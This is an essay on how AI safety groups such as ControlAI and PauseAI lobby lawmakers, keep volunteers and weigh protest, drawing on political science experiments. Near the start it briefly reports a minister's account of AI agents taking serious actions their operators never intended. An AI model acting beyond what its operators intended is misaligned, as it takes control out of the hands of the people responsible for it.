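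The House of Commons also set aside time on 19 November for its first debate in the main chamber on regulating advanced AI. Ben Lake, the Welsh MP who secured the debate, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). That wording nearly matches ControlAI's statement.

It is hard to tell how much of this would have happened anyway. The peer who spoke in January had first raised the subject in the Lords decades earlier, so a 2025 briefing cannot have created that concern. ControlAI was also not the only group helping lawmakers. The MP who opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two PauseAI members for helping to prepare for it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

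AI incidents also gave MPs reasons to act, apart from ControlAI's campaign. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators never intended (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). ControlAI's clearest results are the amendment and the bill, because its staff helped write both.

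### What a signature shows

A lawmaker can sign a statement because a briefing changed her mind, because she already agreed, or because she wanted to end a meeting politely. The signature doesn't show which reason applied, and it doesn't commit her to a vote.

Of the 125 British signatories in May, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which can't pass a UK-wide ban. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 46 of the 650 MPs had signed.

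Signatories can also want different things. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean guardrails and formal recognition of the threat, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Such investment is compatible with the statement, which praises specialised AI, but might be harder to reconcile with a strict ban if it went into more general systems.

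Support for a more demanding measure is better evidence of conviction. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI, describes the statement as a way to build a coalition before making the case for a prohibition, and the letter of September 2026 suggests that this partly worked. If everyone who signed the letter had already signed the statement, roughly three-quarters of ControlAI's supporters in Westminster were willing to go further. However, a backbencher risks little by backing a bill that the government has already rejected.

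Climate campaigners have seen lawmakers' public support disappear when it came to a vote. Citizens' Climate Lobby helped set up the Climate Solutions Caucus, a group in the House of Representatives that Republicans and Democrats joined in equal numbers. By summer 2018 it had more than 40 Republican members, but that July only six House Republicans voted against a resolution condemning a carbon tax. Joining the caucus had let most of its Republican members show concern about the climate without supporting the policy that Citizens' Climate Lobby's volunteers wanted.

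Zero Hour had a similar disappointment in Britain. It has recruited 192 MPs as supporters since 2020, but when its bill came up for debate in January 2025, MPs voted 120 to 7 to adjourn. The bill's sponsor had accepted an offer of talks with ministers, so the vote doesn't prove that the supporters were insincere, but it does show that a long list of supporters can matter little once a government has decided what it wants.

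Staff who work towards clear numerical targets can still fool themselves about their progress, although Miotti and colleagues say they are in no danger of doing so. Staff who are told to increase the number of signatures may learn to prefer easy lawmakers and soft wording, and the total will rise whether or not any votes change. ControlAI has added a more demanding measure, the number of public declarations lawmakers make about extinction or preventing superintelligence after a briefing, which stood at 21 in Britain. It would be better still to record each lawmaker's position on a specific bill before the briefing and compare it with their vote.

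### Experiments on access and persuasion

Donating to political campaigns makes it easier to get a meeting with a member of Congress or their senior staff. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a liberal advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the researchers randomly varied whether the request called them donors or just constituents. Of the offices told that the attendees were donors, 12.5% offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% of those told only that they were constituents.

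Those percentages represent only about a dozen meetings, so the true ratio could be quite different. The experiment also measured only who attended the meeting, not what they did afterwards. The 2.4% may be more useful to a volunteer than the ratio, because someone who asks to see her representative will most likely meet an aide, and it makes sense to prepare for that conversation rather than treat it as a snub.

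AI companies have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This is partly because ControlAI chooses to concentrate on backbenchers. But ministers, rather than backbenchers, usually decide which bills get time in Parliament.

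*The Limits of Lobbying*, by Michael Camp, Emily Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four field experiments on whether lobbying changes votes in two American state legislatures. The researchers randomly chose which legislators lobbyists would approach about real bills, then checked whether those legislators supported the bills more than their colleagues did. They found no detectable effect in any of the four experiments.

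This is the closest thing to a direct test of ControlAI's method, and the result is discouraging. But lobbyists normally choose whom to approach and keep going back for years, and a random list removes the first of these advantages, so the result doesn't prove that lobbying is useless. Zelizer's earlier experiments, in which a legislature's own staff briefed randomly selected members, had better results. Those members became more likely to co-sponsor the bills, and so did colleagues who shared an office with them. Perhaps legislators trust a staff member who isn't promoting a cause. The effect on colleagues supports ControlAI's hope that each supporter makes the next one easier to win.

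Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed another explanation in 2006, that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by supplying the research and drafting that a busy office can't do itself. On this view, ControlAI may have achieved more by drafting Sobel's bill than by persuading the hundredth lawmaker to sign. A local group could do the same on a smaller scale by finding one sympathetic state legislator and offering to gather evidence from the district.

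### Do convinced lawmakers need visible voters?

PauseAI thinks briefings fail later, after the lawmaker has been persuaded. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting a powerful industry, and none of her voters has mentioned the subject. If they had been writing to her about it for six months, the same briefing would have given her something she could defend to her colleagues.

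The invented story is based on a real encounter. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian Green member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support.

Her request is weak evidence for the theory. "Come back when more people agree" is a convenient reply for any politician who would rather not act, and it flatters campaigners. Bricmont may also depend more on her party than on any group of letter-writers, because Belgian members of the European Parliament win their seats from party lists in very large constituencies.

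An experiment in New Mexico supports PauseAI's view more strongly. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters about a plan to spend part of a budget surplus on tax rebates. They sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the state's House of Representatives their own districts' results. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. The Michigan calls about bullying in schools also support PauseAI's view.

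Other legislators have ignored such information. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered more than 2,000 American state legislators free reports on their constituents' views on several issues. Few opened them, and the offer didn't make legislators any better at judging local opinion. The New Mexico letters may have worked because they concerned a single upcoming vote.

ControlAI's record in Britain shows that lawmakers will give some kinds of support with hardly any pressure from voters. Its subscribers there had sent about 10,000 emails by May 2026, but lgonza estimates that these led directly to only five to ten of the 125 signatures. Nearly all the rest came from meetings. Da Rui and Fournes could fairly reply that signing carries little political risk, and that their argument concerns decisions that make powerful enemies.

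Burnham's change of tone is a harder case for them. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must remain in control of AI. He proposed four principles, which are much less than a law but included rapid reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. Byrne (2026) gives the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham attributed the intervention to a warning from the government's AI Security Institute and to conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He also mentioned a sharp rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. In explaining the intervention, he mentioned neither voters nor campaigners, although ControlAI had briefed his office's staff at some point since 2024. But a prime minister might prefer to credit experts over pressure groups.

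da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong movement behind them. They think AI is different because companies and states have so much more to gain from continuing. That seems plausible. Expert warnings can apparently move a government to state principles, while voters probably matter more when a lawmaker has to cast a vote that the industry will punish.

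A campaigner can test whether a lack of visible voter support is what holds a particular lawmaker back. If a senator says she agrees but needs to hear from more people, the group can ask how many letters from her district would be enough and what she would do once they arrived. If she answers "fifty, and I'll co-sponsor the bill", the letters are worth collecting. If she won't name a number, something else is probably stopping her.

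### Elections

Voters can also pressure lawmakers by threatening to vote them out. The November 2026 midterms were the first US congressional elections in which groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation had tens of millions of dollars to spend.

Leading the Future, the network of pro-industry funds, had raised about $125 million by the start of the year. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It wants a lighter national standard instead of a patchwork of state AI laws. Meta put about $65 million into separate funds for state elections. On the other side, the former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. It is unrelated to the London polling firm of the same name. Anthropic gave Public First's campaigning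 arm $20 million in February 2026.

Election results alone can't show how much difference this money made. Political funds tend to back candidates who are already likely to win, so their win rates overstate their influence. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that served as a model for Leading the Future, supported winners in nearly all its 2024 races, but many of those seats were safe.

Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that advertising and canvassing have, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections, because most voters follow their party. Campaigns had more influence in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters know little about them. A few million dollars may therefore change more votes in a primary than in a general election.

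Campaign spending can also influence politicians it doesn't target, by making them afraid that they could be next. In 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Its advertisements hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Both candidates lost, and although they might have lost anyway, other politicians could see that opposing the cryptocurrency industry might lose them an election. A state legislator considering an AI bill in 2027 may have the same fear about Leading the Future, whatever its spending achieved in 2026.

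AI safety groups can't easily threaten lawmakers with losing votes, because few people choose a candidate based on AI policy. Someone worried about AI has more influence in a low-turnout primary, where a few dozen volunteers can matter. In 2020 the Sunrise Movement's young volunteers campaigned for Senator Ed Markey, co-author of the Green New Deal, against a primary challenger from the Kennedy family. Markey won by about ten points, but he was also a well-funded incumbent, so the volunteers can't take credit for the whole margin.

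People who dislike party politics can ask every candidate the same question at a public meeting and publish the answers. A specific question, such as "Would you vote to require independent tests of the most powerful AI systems before release?", is harder to dodge than asking whether they worry about AI. American charities may do this too if they treat all candidates alike, although the law forbids them to endorse anyone.

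### Citizens' assemblies

A *citizens' assembly* offers a role in policy to a few of the people who would never lobby a politician or campaign for one. Its members are ordinary people, chosen partly by lottery, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. One of Extinction Rebellion's three main demands is a citizens' assembly on climate change.

Climate Assembly UK, which six House of Commons committees set up in 2020, shows how the lottery works. The organisers sent invitations to 30,000 randomly selected addresses, and fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part. A computer chose 110 of them to match the population in age, sex, education, ethnicity and home region, and 108 stayed to the end. The organisers also matched them on how worried they were about climate change, so that the assembly wouldn't consist of enthusiasts. An AI assembly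 would need the same precaution, since people who fear AI or work with it would be more likely to reply.

The members recommended many measures, including a tax that rises the more often someone flies. The government has not introduced this tax. It had not commissioned the assembly, so it had made no promises to the members.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the 150 members of the Citizens' Convention for Climate that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and his government weakened many of the others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours.

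The French government claimed to have carried out most of the proposals at least in part, while critics who counted only those adopted in full found a small minority. In 2021, the assembly's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work.

Ireland's parliament took its assembly's work further. In 2017, the assembly's 99 citizens approved 13 recommendations on climate change by large majorities. Parliament then created a special committee to respond to them, and the committee accepted most. Ireland later passed a law that raises its carbon tax every year until 2030, close to what the assembly had asked for, but it never adopted the proposed tax on farm emissions. The special committee may explain why Ireland did better than Britain, because it obliged politicians from every party to answer each recommendation. The Irish list was also much shorter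 than the French one.

Assemblies on AI have been smaller and less influential. In November 2023, a People's Panel of 11 members of the public attended events held alongside the British government's AI safety summit and called for more public involvement in decisions about AI. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it asked 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI over three weekends. By then, European negotiators had agreed on the main terms of the EU's AI Act, so the panel could at most affect how governments applied the law.

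People can't volunteer for a citizens' assembly and are very unlikely to be invited to one, so the practical step for a worried person is to ask a council or a parliamentary committee to hold one. The request should include a deadline for officials to answer each recommendation, and the assembly should meet before the main decisions are made, unlike the Belgian one.

A campaign that asks for an assembly also has to accept that the assembly may not support its demands. Extinction Rebellion wanted Britain to reach net zero emissions by 2025, but the committees asked Climate Assembly UK how to reach it by 2050, so its members never voted on 2025. An assembly on AI could hear the case for a pause and reject it, or its organisers could ask only how schools and hospitals should use AI.

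## Turning first-time supporters into lasting members

A petition or an email drive can give a campaign thousands of names in a week, but most of those people never do anything else for it. Volunteers like those at Citizens' Climate Lobby are useful largely because they return to the same office year after year. *Retention* is the share of participants still active after a given time, and AI groups seem to publish almost no figures for it. Most of the evidence on how to improve it comes from American health and environmental groups.

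### Mobilising and organising

For her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, Hahrie Han, the political scientist who ran the pledge experiment with health-care supporters, examined why some local groups involve far more people than others. She studied two national associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists. She told Good Authority that she compared pairs of chapters that worked on the same issue in similar communities and attracted similar people, but differed greatly in how well they involved them.

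Han distinguishes three ways of working. A *lone wolf* relies on expertise, for example by writing a legal brief, and needs no volunteers. *Mobilising* means getting many people who already support the cause to take a single action. *Organising* means training and connecting people so that they take responsibility and recruit others. Given 300 supporters in Senator Diaz's district, a mobiliser would send them all a link to an email form. An organiser would phone some of them, ask two to host a letter-writing evening, and help them plan it.

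The stronger chapters did both. According to Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists*, a summary of the book, they gave volunteers work to do together, so that someone bored by phone calls might still come for the company. They set the goal but let volunteers choose how to reach it, and they explained how each task fitted into the campaign. Their leaders taught skills, as mobilisers do, but also talked with volunteers about what went well or badly. They formed temporary teams for short-term goals as well as standing committees.

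Commons Library describes an Australian campaign that gave volunteers that freedom. In 2013, supporters of Cathy McGowan, an independent candidate in the rural seat of Indi, held about fifty kitchen-table conversations with almost 500 residents. Volunteers signed a statement of values and could then do more or less what they liked. Some raised $200 to buy flowers from a struggling florist and gave them to elderly people. McGowan won by 439 votes, so few that almost anything might have decided the result.

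Han chose her pairs of chapters knowing which one in each pair was doing better, so active volunteers may have made organising possible, rather than organising making volunteers active. She also acknowledges, in Scholars Strategy Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), that most of the people she studied were white and middle or upper class. Organising is also slow, while mobilising quickly produces numbers to show funders, which is one reason groups with little money keep choosing it.

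Andrews, Ganz and colleagues (2010), in *Leadership, Membership, and Voice*, looked for similar patterns in surveys of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation with 343 local groups. Groups with more members had more participants, but mainly because they had more core activists, the people who do most of the work. In the fullest analysis, of 167 groups, those with twice as many core activists had about 23% more participants. Participation was also higher where leaders worked as a team. Money from headquarters and a favourable political setting didn't seem to raise it. The surveys were taken at one point in time, so groups with many participants may also find core activists more easily.

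### What Han's experiments add

Han's field experiments test the narrower idea that people do more for an organisation that seems to know them. *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (Han, 2016) reports three of these experiments, including the pledge emails. In another, an organisation emailed new members to ask them to recruit three people each to sign a petition. Members whose email mentioned that they had just joined were three times as likely to recruit others, according to Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation*.

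In the third experiment, callers invited people who had been to one event to come to another. Some callers first asked what the person had thought of the earlier event. Magee reports that 11.0% of the people who were asked this came, compared with 1.4% of those who got a standard call. Commons Library gives 42% and 12.5%. These higher figures may count only people who answered the phone. That would make them less reliable, because people willing to have the longer conversation were probably keener to begin with.

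The differences are large on either count. But each experiment measured only one further action, and no participants received training or took charge of anything, so the experiments are better evidence about mobilising than about organising. The Commons Library reviewer also worried that a campaign could use such wording as a trick, without forming any relationship. A group that writes "we've valued your thoughts" to someone it will never speak to may gain one signature but make that supporter more suspicious.

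### Ganz's stories and teams

Marshall Ganz, who co-led the Sierra Club study, learned organising in the civil rights movement and with the United Farm Workers, and now teaches it at Harvard. He asks organisers to begin with personal stories. A *story of self* explains why the speaker acts, a *story of us* describes what the listeners have in common, and a *story of now* presents a choice they face today. Ruth might tell a meeting how she and her neighbours saved their bus route, an example of ordinary people winning that most talks about extinction lack. She could then point out that many people in the room have also fought for something local, and ask them to visit Senator Diaz's office on Thursday.

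Those who respond form small teams. Each team agrees on a purpose, some rules and a separate job for every member. Ganz wants leaders to spend much of their time coaching others to lead, so that the work doesn't end when one person moves away.

Han tested personal stories separately in 2009, in an experiment that Magee describes. Research assistants stopped 166 pedestrians and asked them to support an environmental group. Some heard facts about water pollution, while others also heard about a lake where the speaker had learned to swim. Of those who heard the personal story, 68% donated, compared with 49% of the others. However, donating on the street takes much less commitment than membership. The assistants also knew which version they were giving, so they may have delivered the personal one with more feeling.

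The best-known example of the team structure is Barack Obama's presidential campaign, which Ganz helped train in 2008. Han told Good Authority that by 2012, 30,000 volunteers were leading 10,000 neighbourhood teams, which brought 2.2 million volunteers into the campaign. The campaign also had a famous candidate, a lot of money and a fixed end date. After the 2008 election, the volunteer network became part of the Democratic National Committee and much of it faded, so good training evidently doesn't keep teams going without a continuing purpose.

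Associations Now's *Study Looks at What Drives Volunteer Leaders Commitment* (2013) describes a further study of more than 1,600 Sierra Club leaders, who gave more to the club when their team worked well together. There seems to be no randomised trial of Ganz's whole method. The evidence for small teams is encouraging but comes from surveys and one unusual campaign.

### From a first email to responsibility for others

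Suppose 60 of the 300 supporters in Senator Diaz's district emailed her before the vote. The group can send them all a thank-you message or phone each of them. At ten minutes each, the calls take ten hours, but the caller can say how the senator voted and ask what the supporter thought of it. If several of the 60 don't remember writing, the group has waited too long to call. A second contact can help a little. In *When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout?* (2016), reminder calls raised turnout by 1.2 percentage points among people the campaign had already contacted.

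The call should end with an invitation to something specific, preferably from someone the supporter knows. Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016) found that private messages to an advocacy group's Twitter followers greatly increased support for a petition, while public tweets had no effect. Addressing people as "organizers" made no detectable difference, so a title doesn't replace giving supporters something specific to do. Friends seem to matter even more for riskier activities. Da Rui and Fournes cite Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 voter registration campaign in Mississippi, which found that applicants who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in their ties to other participants and their organising experience, rather than in conviction. However, relying on friends fills a group with people like its founders, and if every newcomer already knows somebody on the committee,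 the invitations aren't reaching anyone else.

A newcomer to a meeting needs a small job with an end date. Owen, who knows about form letters, might record which offices send real answers. Many groups don't assign such jobs because preparing and checking one often takes an experienced volunteer longer than doing it herself. Newcomers then come to two meetings, listen and don't return, while the few regular volunteers complain that nobody helps.

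Training is useful when people face a task that frightens them. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article, recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician and leaving a first meeting "confused and demoralised". The chapter now shares sample emails, and an experienced volunteer can come to the meeting or discuss it afterwards. This support takes time from the people who are best at lobbying, and some trainees will leave anyway. The group should worry if people keep attending workshops but never book a meeting.

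The last step is to make someone responsible for other volunteers. Han describes a doctor she calls Dale, who helped at a phone bank and then ran one himself while other leaders guided him. New leaders make mistakes, and founders have to accept decisions they wouldn't have made. One test of shared responsibility is whether the group still meets when its founder goes on holiday for a month. Adding committees isn't the same as sharing responsibility, and Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that too many meetings reduced the commitment of the Sierra Club's leaders.

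### What happens to 1,000 sign-ups

All the rates in this example are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| Step | Assumed rate | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sign up online | | 1,000 |
| Answer a personal call or message | 40% | 400 |
| Come to a first meeting | 25% | 100 |
| Take a defined role | 40% | 40 |
| Remain active after six months | 50% | 20 |
| Become responsible for other volunteers | 25% | 5 |

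Five organisers is a plausible result, though it may look low. The Sierra Club had about 750,000 members and 12,500 leadership posts, or one for every 60 members, and its members had joined an organisation, which takes more commitment than clicking a link.

Doubling any one of the rates would produce ten organisers instead of five, but some options take more work than others. If twice as many people come to a first meeting, the group has to find 80 roles instead of 40 and support everyone who takes one. If the group doubles the last rate, it has to coach only the 20 people who are already active. A group short of experienced volunteers should therefore usually start with the rates near the bottom of the table.

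Over several years, another rate matters more, the share of organisers who stay. Suppose the group gets 1,000 new sign-ups every six months, and therefore five new organisers. If *r* is the share of existing organisers who stay for the next six months, then

$$O_{\text{next}} = r \times O_{\text{now}} + 5$$

where *O* is the number of organisers. If half of them stay each time, the group has about 10 organisers after ten intakes, which takes roughly five years. If three-quarters stay, it has 19, almost as many as it would get by doubling the number of sign-ups. If 90% stay, it has 33.

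Organisers can also train their own successors. With three-quarters staying every six months, the average organiser lasts two years. If each trains one successor in that time, the successors replace everyone who leaves, and every intake adds five more. If each trains two, the number of organisers grows by a quarter every six months even without new sign-ups. PauseAI calls this *recursive organising*, and it is the best argument for spending scarce time on a few people. A group with nine days until a vote needs as many emails as it can get, so this approach wouldn't help it.

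### Hubs, chapters and a central list

The Sunrise Movement let young people start a local hub with little involvement from national staff, provided they accepted its principles. This allowed it to grow from a few dozen hubs in 2018 to several hundred within about two years. Fridays for Future was even looser. It had no formal membership in most places, and a pupil could in effect start a branch by sitting outside a town hall with a sign on a Friday. In Germany, local groups sent delegates to national phone calls. But when groups are this open, organizers may not know who came last week and so can't phone them.

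PauseAI gives its groups more structure. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a local leader plan a first event, travels to the city for it, and adds the new group to a monthly call. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that some groups have ended because one or two people became busy or moved away, and the national chapter now tries to keep a group going when its leader leaves. They say that by mid-2026 the federation had more than fifteen national groups and was receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month, after spending less than $600,000 in three years. It couldn't take in newcomers as fast as they arrived, although some chapters had room.

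The French chapter is the strongest example, with more than 100 paying members, its own paid staff, and ten local groups started in about six months. Dues provide some evidence of retention because members have to keep choosing to pay, while an application shows only that someone was interested when they applied.

ControlAI instead uses a central list, setting weekly five-minute tasks through a service called Microcommit. If all of the roughly 2,000 people who agreed to do the tasks took part, they would contribute about 167 hours a week, or as much as four full-time employees. This suits people who have small children or live hours from the nearest group. But each person works alone, so the task itself has to motivate them, whereas Han's stronger chapters relied on members' company to keep people involved in weeks when the task didn't.

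Miotti and colleagues say that ControlAI lacks the staff to organise its supporters properly, and that they would use a larger budget to coach local leaders and fund events. A cheaper first step would be to introduce supporters who live near each other and have done the weekly task ten times.

PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. Its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people by early 2025, and about 300 marched in London in February 2026. However, PauseAI organised that march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and says that each supplied about half the marchers, so part of the increase came from the alliance. Even at the claimed rate, it would take almost seven years to get from 300 marchers to a million. Attendance also doesn't measure retention, because 300 people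 could march in February and an entirely different 600 in September.

### Why climate groups shrank after 2019

Fridays for Future shows how quickly a large movement can lose people. Its German organisers counted 1.4 million protesters on 20 September 2019, about 620,000 in September 2021, 280,000 a year later and 75,000 in September 2024. Organisers usually overestimate turnout, but turnout clearly fell over this period.

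The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the sudden stop in 2020, when lockdowns closed schools and banned gatherings, but it explains the later losses less well. Hundreds of thousands of people still turned out for an occasion in 2021, when the strike took place two days before a national election. By 2022, the war in Ukraine and energy prices dominated the news, and strikers who were 16 in 2019 had left school. Some organisers were also exhausted. Disputes about other subjects made matters worse, as in 2023, when the German branch publicly distanced itself from Greta Thunberg's statements about Gaza.

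Sunrise's hubs declined too. In 2022, William Lawrence, one of its founders, argued that the movement had been much better at absorbing people when climate was in the news than at sustaining local organising at other times. That is one insider's opinion, and nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the decline. Most of these causes were outside the groups' control, but a group can plan what its members will do in quiet months. School groups also know when their leaders will graduate and need to replace them before then.

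AI groups have the same weakness if they recruit mainly after alarming news. They may have an advantage because fewer of them depend on school pupils.

### Drift and people nobody supervises

Giving volunteers freedom keeps them interested, but it also lets them move a group away from its founders' purpose. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's article, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. The chapter tries to bring its conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. But if half the members would rather talk about data centres, the leaders may eventually have to change the group's focus or lose many of those members.

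PauseAI requires every chapter to accept a charter and every member to sign a code of conduct. Chapters run their own campaigns but can't contradict the federation's mission or public positions. They must pass important press requests to the central organisation, which can withdraw their right to use the name. These rules are sensible, but they apply only to people who have agreed to them, so they don't cover PauseAI US. One commenter argued that the public will credit or blame both PauseAI and PauseAI US for what either does, as long as they share a name.

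Withdrawing a licence also comes after the damage is done. The alleged threat to OpenAI reportedly came from a senior member of Stop AI, so supervising only newcomers wouldn't have been enough. A group can appoint two people to whom anyone can report a worrying remark, exclude those who advocate violence, and require volunteers to work in pairs. Local groups have some advantage over mailing lists here, because people who meet every fortnight may notice when someone becomes isolated or starts talking differently.

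That works only if a trusted person is present. PauseAI Germany sends an experienced volunteer to each new group's first event, which limits how fast it can expand. But if no volunteer is available, a city can wait, and its supporters can write letters in the meantime.

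## Deciding whether to protest and how far to disrupt

Unlike a mailing list, a local group whose members know each other can gather where other people will see them. Most AI safety groups have kept to legal marches and small pickets, but a few activists have gone on hunger strike or locked doors. Climate groups have argued for years about whether such tactics help.

### What a protest can do

A protest shows officials how many people care enough to give up their free time, and it gives journalists something to film, which letters don't. It can also make inaction harder to sustain. A company with protesters outside has to pay for security and answer questions from its staff, and a minister may have to explain her inaction on the evening news.

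Protests can also recruit people, though organisers easily miss the chance. The form on Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a London march in December 2026, collects an email address and postcode and lets people tick how they would like to help, from fundraising to running an event at their university. People who turn up without signing up can leave without giving their names, so someone has to collect contact details in the crowd.

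Few protests do all of this well. A roadblock may lead the news but recruit almost nobody, while a dull rally in a park may recruit twenty volunteers.

### Worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment

The sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Social Movements, 1768–2004* (2004), argued that demonstrators try to display the same four qualities whatever their cause. *Worthiness* means looking like people who should be taken seriously, which is why marches often have clergy, nurses or parents with pushchairs at the front. Demonstrators show *unity* with a shared banner or chant, and *numbers* by filling a street. *Commitment* is willingness to endure something unpleasant, such as arrest, hunger or two hours in the rain. Tilly thought that a lot of one quality could make up for a shortage of another, but that lacking any of them completely would ruin the effect.

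| Signal | Permitted march | Hunger strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Usually high, since families and professionals can come | Depends on whether onlookers see sacrifice or emotional blackmail | Often low among the people it delays |
| Unity | Hard to show when allies bring their own placards | High, since a few people make one demand | High inside the group, but other groups may disown it |
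| Numbers | Its main strength, if people come | Very low | Usually low |
| Commitment | Low, since it costs an afternoon | Very high | High, since participants risk arrest |

These rough judgements suggest that a group with 30 members gains little by marching through a capital city, because a march needs a large crowd to be effective. But the same 30 people could fill the pavement outside a library where a lawmaker is speaking.

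Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested Tilly's idea in *Demonstrating Power* (2017). They showed Belgian politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited to vary the four signals. The politicians moved closest to the demonstrators' position when the crowd was large and its members agreed with each other. Worthiness and commitment had less influence. The study measured opinions and intentions right after the clip, not votes. Still, the result is discouraging for hunger strikers, who mainly show commitment, and for coalitions that bring a dozen causes to one march.

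Large numbers don't guarantee success either. In February 2003, around a million people marched in London against invading Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the following month. Campaigners sometimes cite a rule that no government can withstand a movement once 3.5% of the population takes part, which in Britain would be about 2.4 million people. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth derived that figure from campaigns to overthrow governments or drive out occupying armies, and has warned against treating it as an absolute law. It may not apply to a campaign to get a bill on AI through Parliament.

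### Evidence that protests change votes

Popular causes attract big crowds and also win votes, so a correlation between protests and election results proves little. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. On 15 April 2009, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies across the United States against taxes and government spending, and it rained on some of them. Rain keeps people at home, but a wet day in April 2009 would not obviously affect an election in November 2010 in any other way. The researchers therefore compared rainy and dry counties that had been equally likely to get rain that day.

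More people came where it stayed dry, and in those places the local movement grew stronger afterwards and Republicans won more votes in 2010. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively. To estimate the effect per person, the researchers essentially divided the difference in votes between dry and wet counties by the difference in protesters. If, hypothetically, dry counties had 100 more protesters and 1,000 more Republican votes than similar wet ones, each extra protester would account for ten votes. The actual estimates were between about 7 and 14.

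A well-attended first rally more likely had its effect by leaving behind a bigger local group, which then had eighteen months to campaign, than by each marcher persuading ten neighbours in an afternoon. The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because rain falls on whole regions at once. There were therefore far fewer independent cases than counties, and chance could account for more of the difference.

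The German school strikes are closer to the AI case, because they were about a future danger and most of the strikers couldn't vote. *The Power of Youth* (Marc Fabel, Matthias Flückiger and colleagues, 2022) used mobile phone location data to estimate how many people from each area joined nearly 4,000 climate protests in 2019. The Green Party later won more votes in areas that sent more strikers. The researchers found signs that children had persuaded their parents, that local newspapers wrote more about the environment, and that Green politicians posted more about the climate. This evidence is weaker than the rainfall evidence, because areas with many strikers may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. In a separate German study, Antonio Valentim (2023) found that the Greens gained most where protests happened repeatedly.

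A single protest usually has a small effect on opinion. Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl (2024) compared 24,535 answers to a German survey from the days just before and after climate protests. Concern about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards. They found no group whose concern clearly fell, even after confrontational protests.

Violence by protesters can turn voters against their cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Newspapers wrote about civil rights after these protests, especially when police or vigilantes had attacked the marchers, but wrote more about crime and disorder after protesters used violence. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate that the riots after Martin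 Luther King's assassination in April 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans. That range is wide, but even a small shift could have mattered, because Richard Nixon won the popular vote that year by less than one point.

Many of the nonviolent protesters Wasow studied broke the law, for example by sitting at lunch counters reserved for white customers, so his findings are evidence against violent protest but not against all illegal protest.

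Someone moved by an AI march has no obvious party to vote for, whereas people moved by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican and German parents moved by their children could vote Green. The success of an AI protest therefore probably depends more on how it benefits the group behind it, or on whether it reaches a lawmaker who is already undecided.

### How a disliked group can help a moderate one

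The *radical flank effect* is the change in support for moderate groups caused by the presence of more radical ones. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals may benefit everyone working on a subject by drawing attention to it, or may taint the whole movement by doing something violent.

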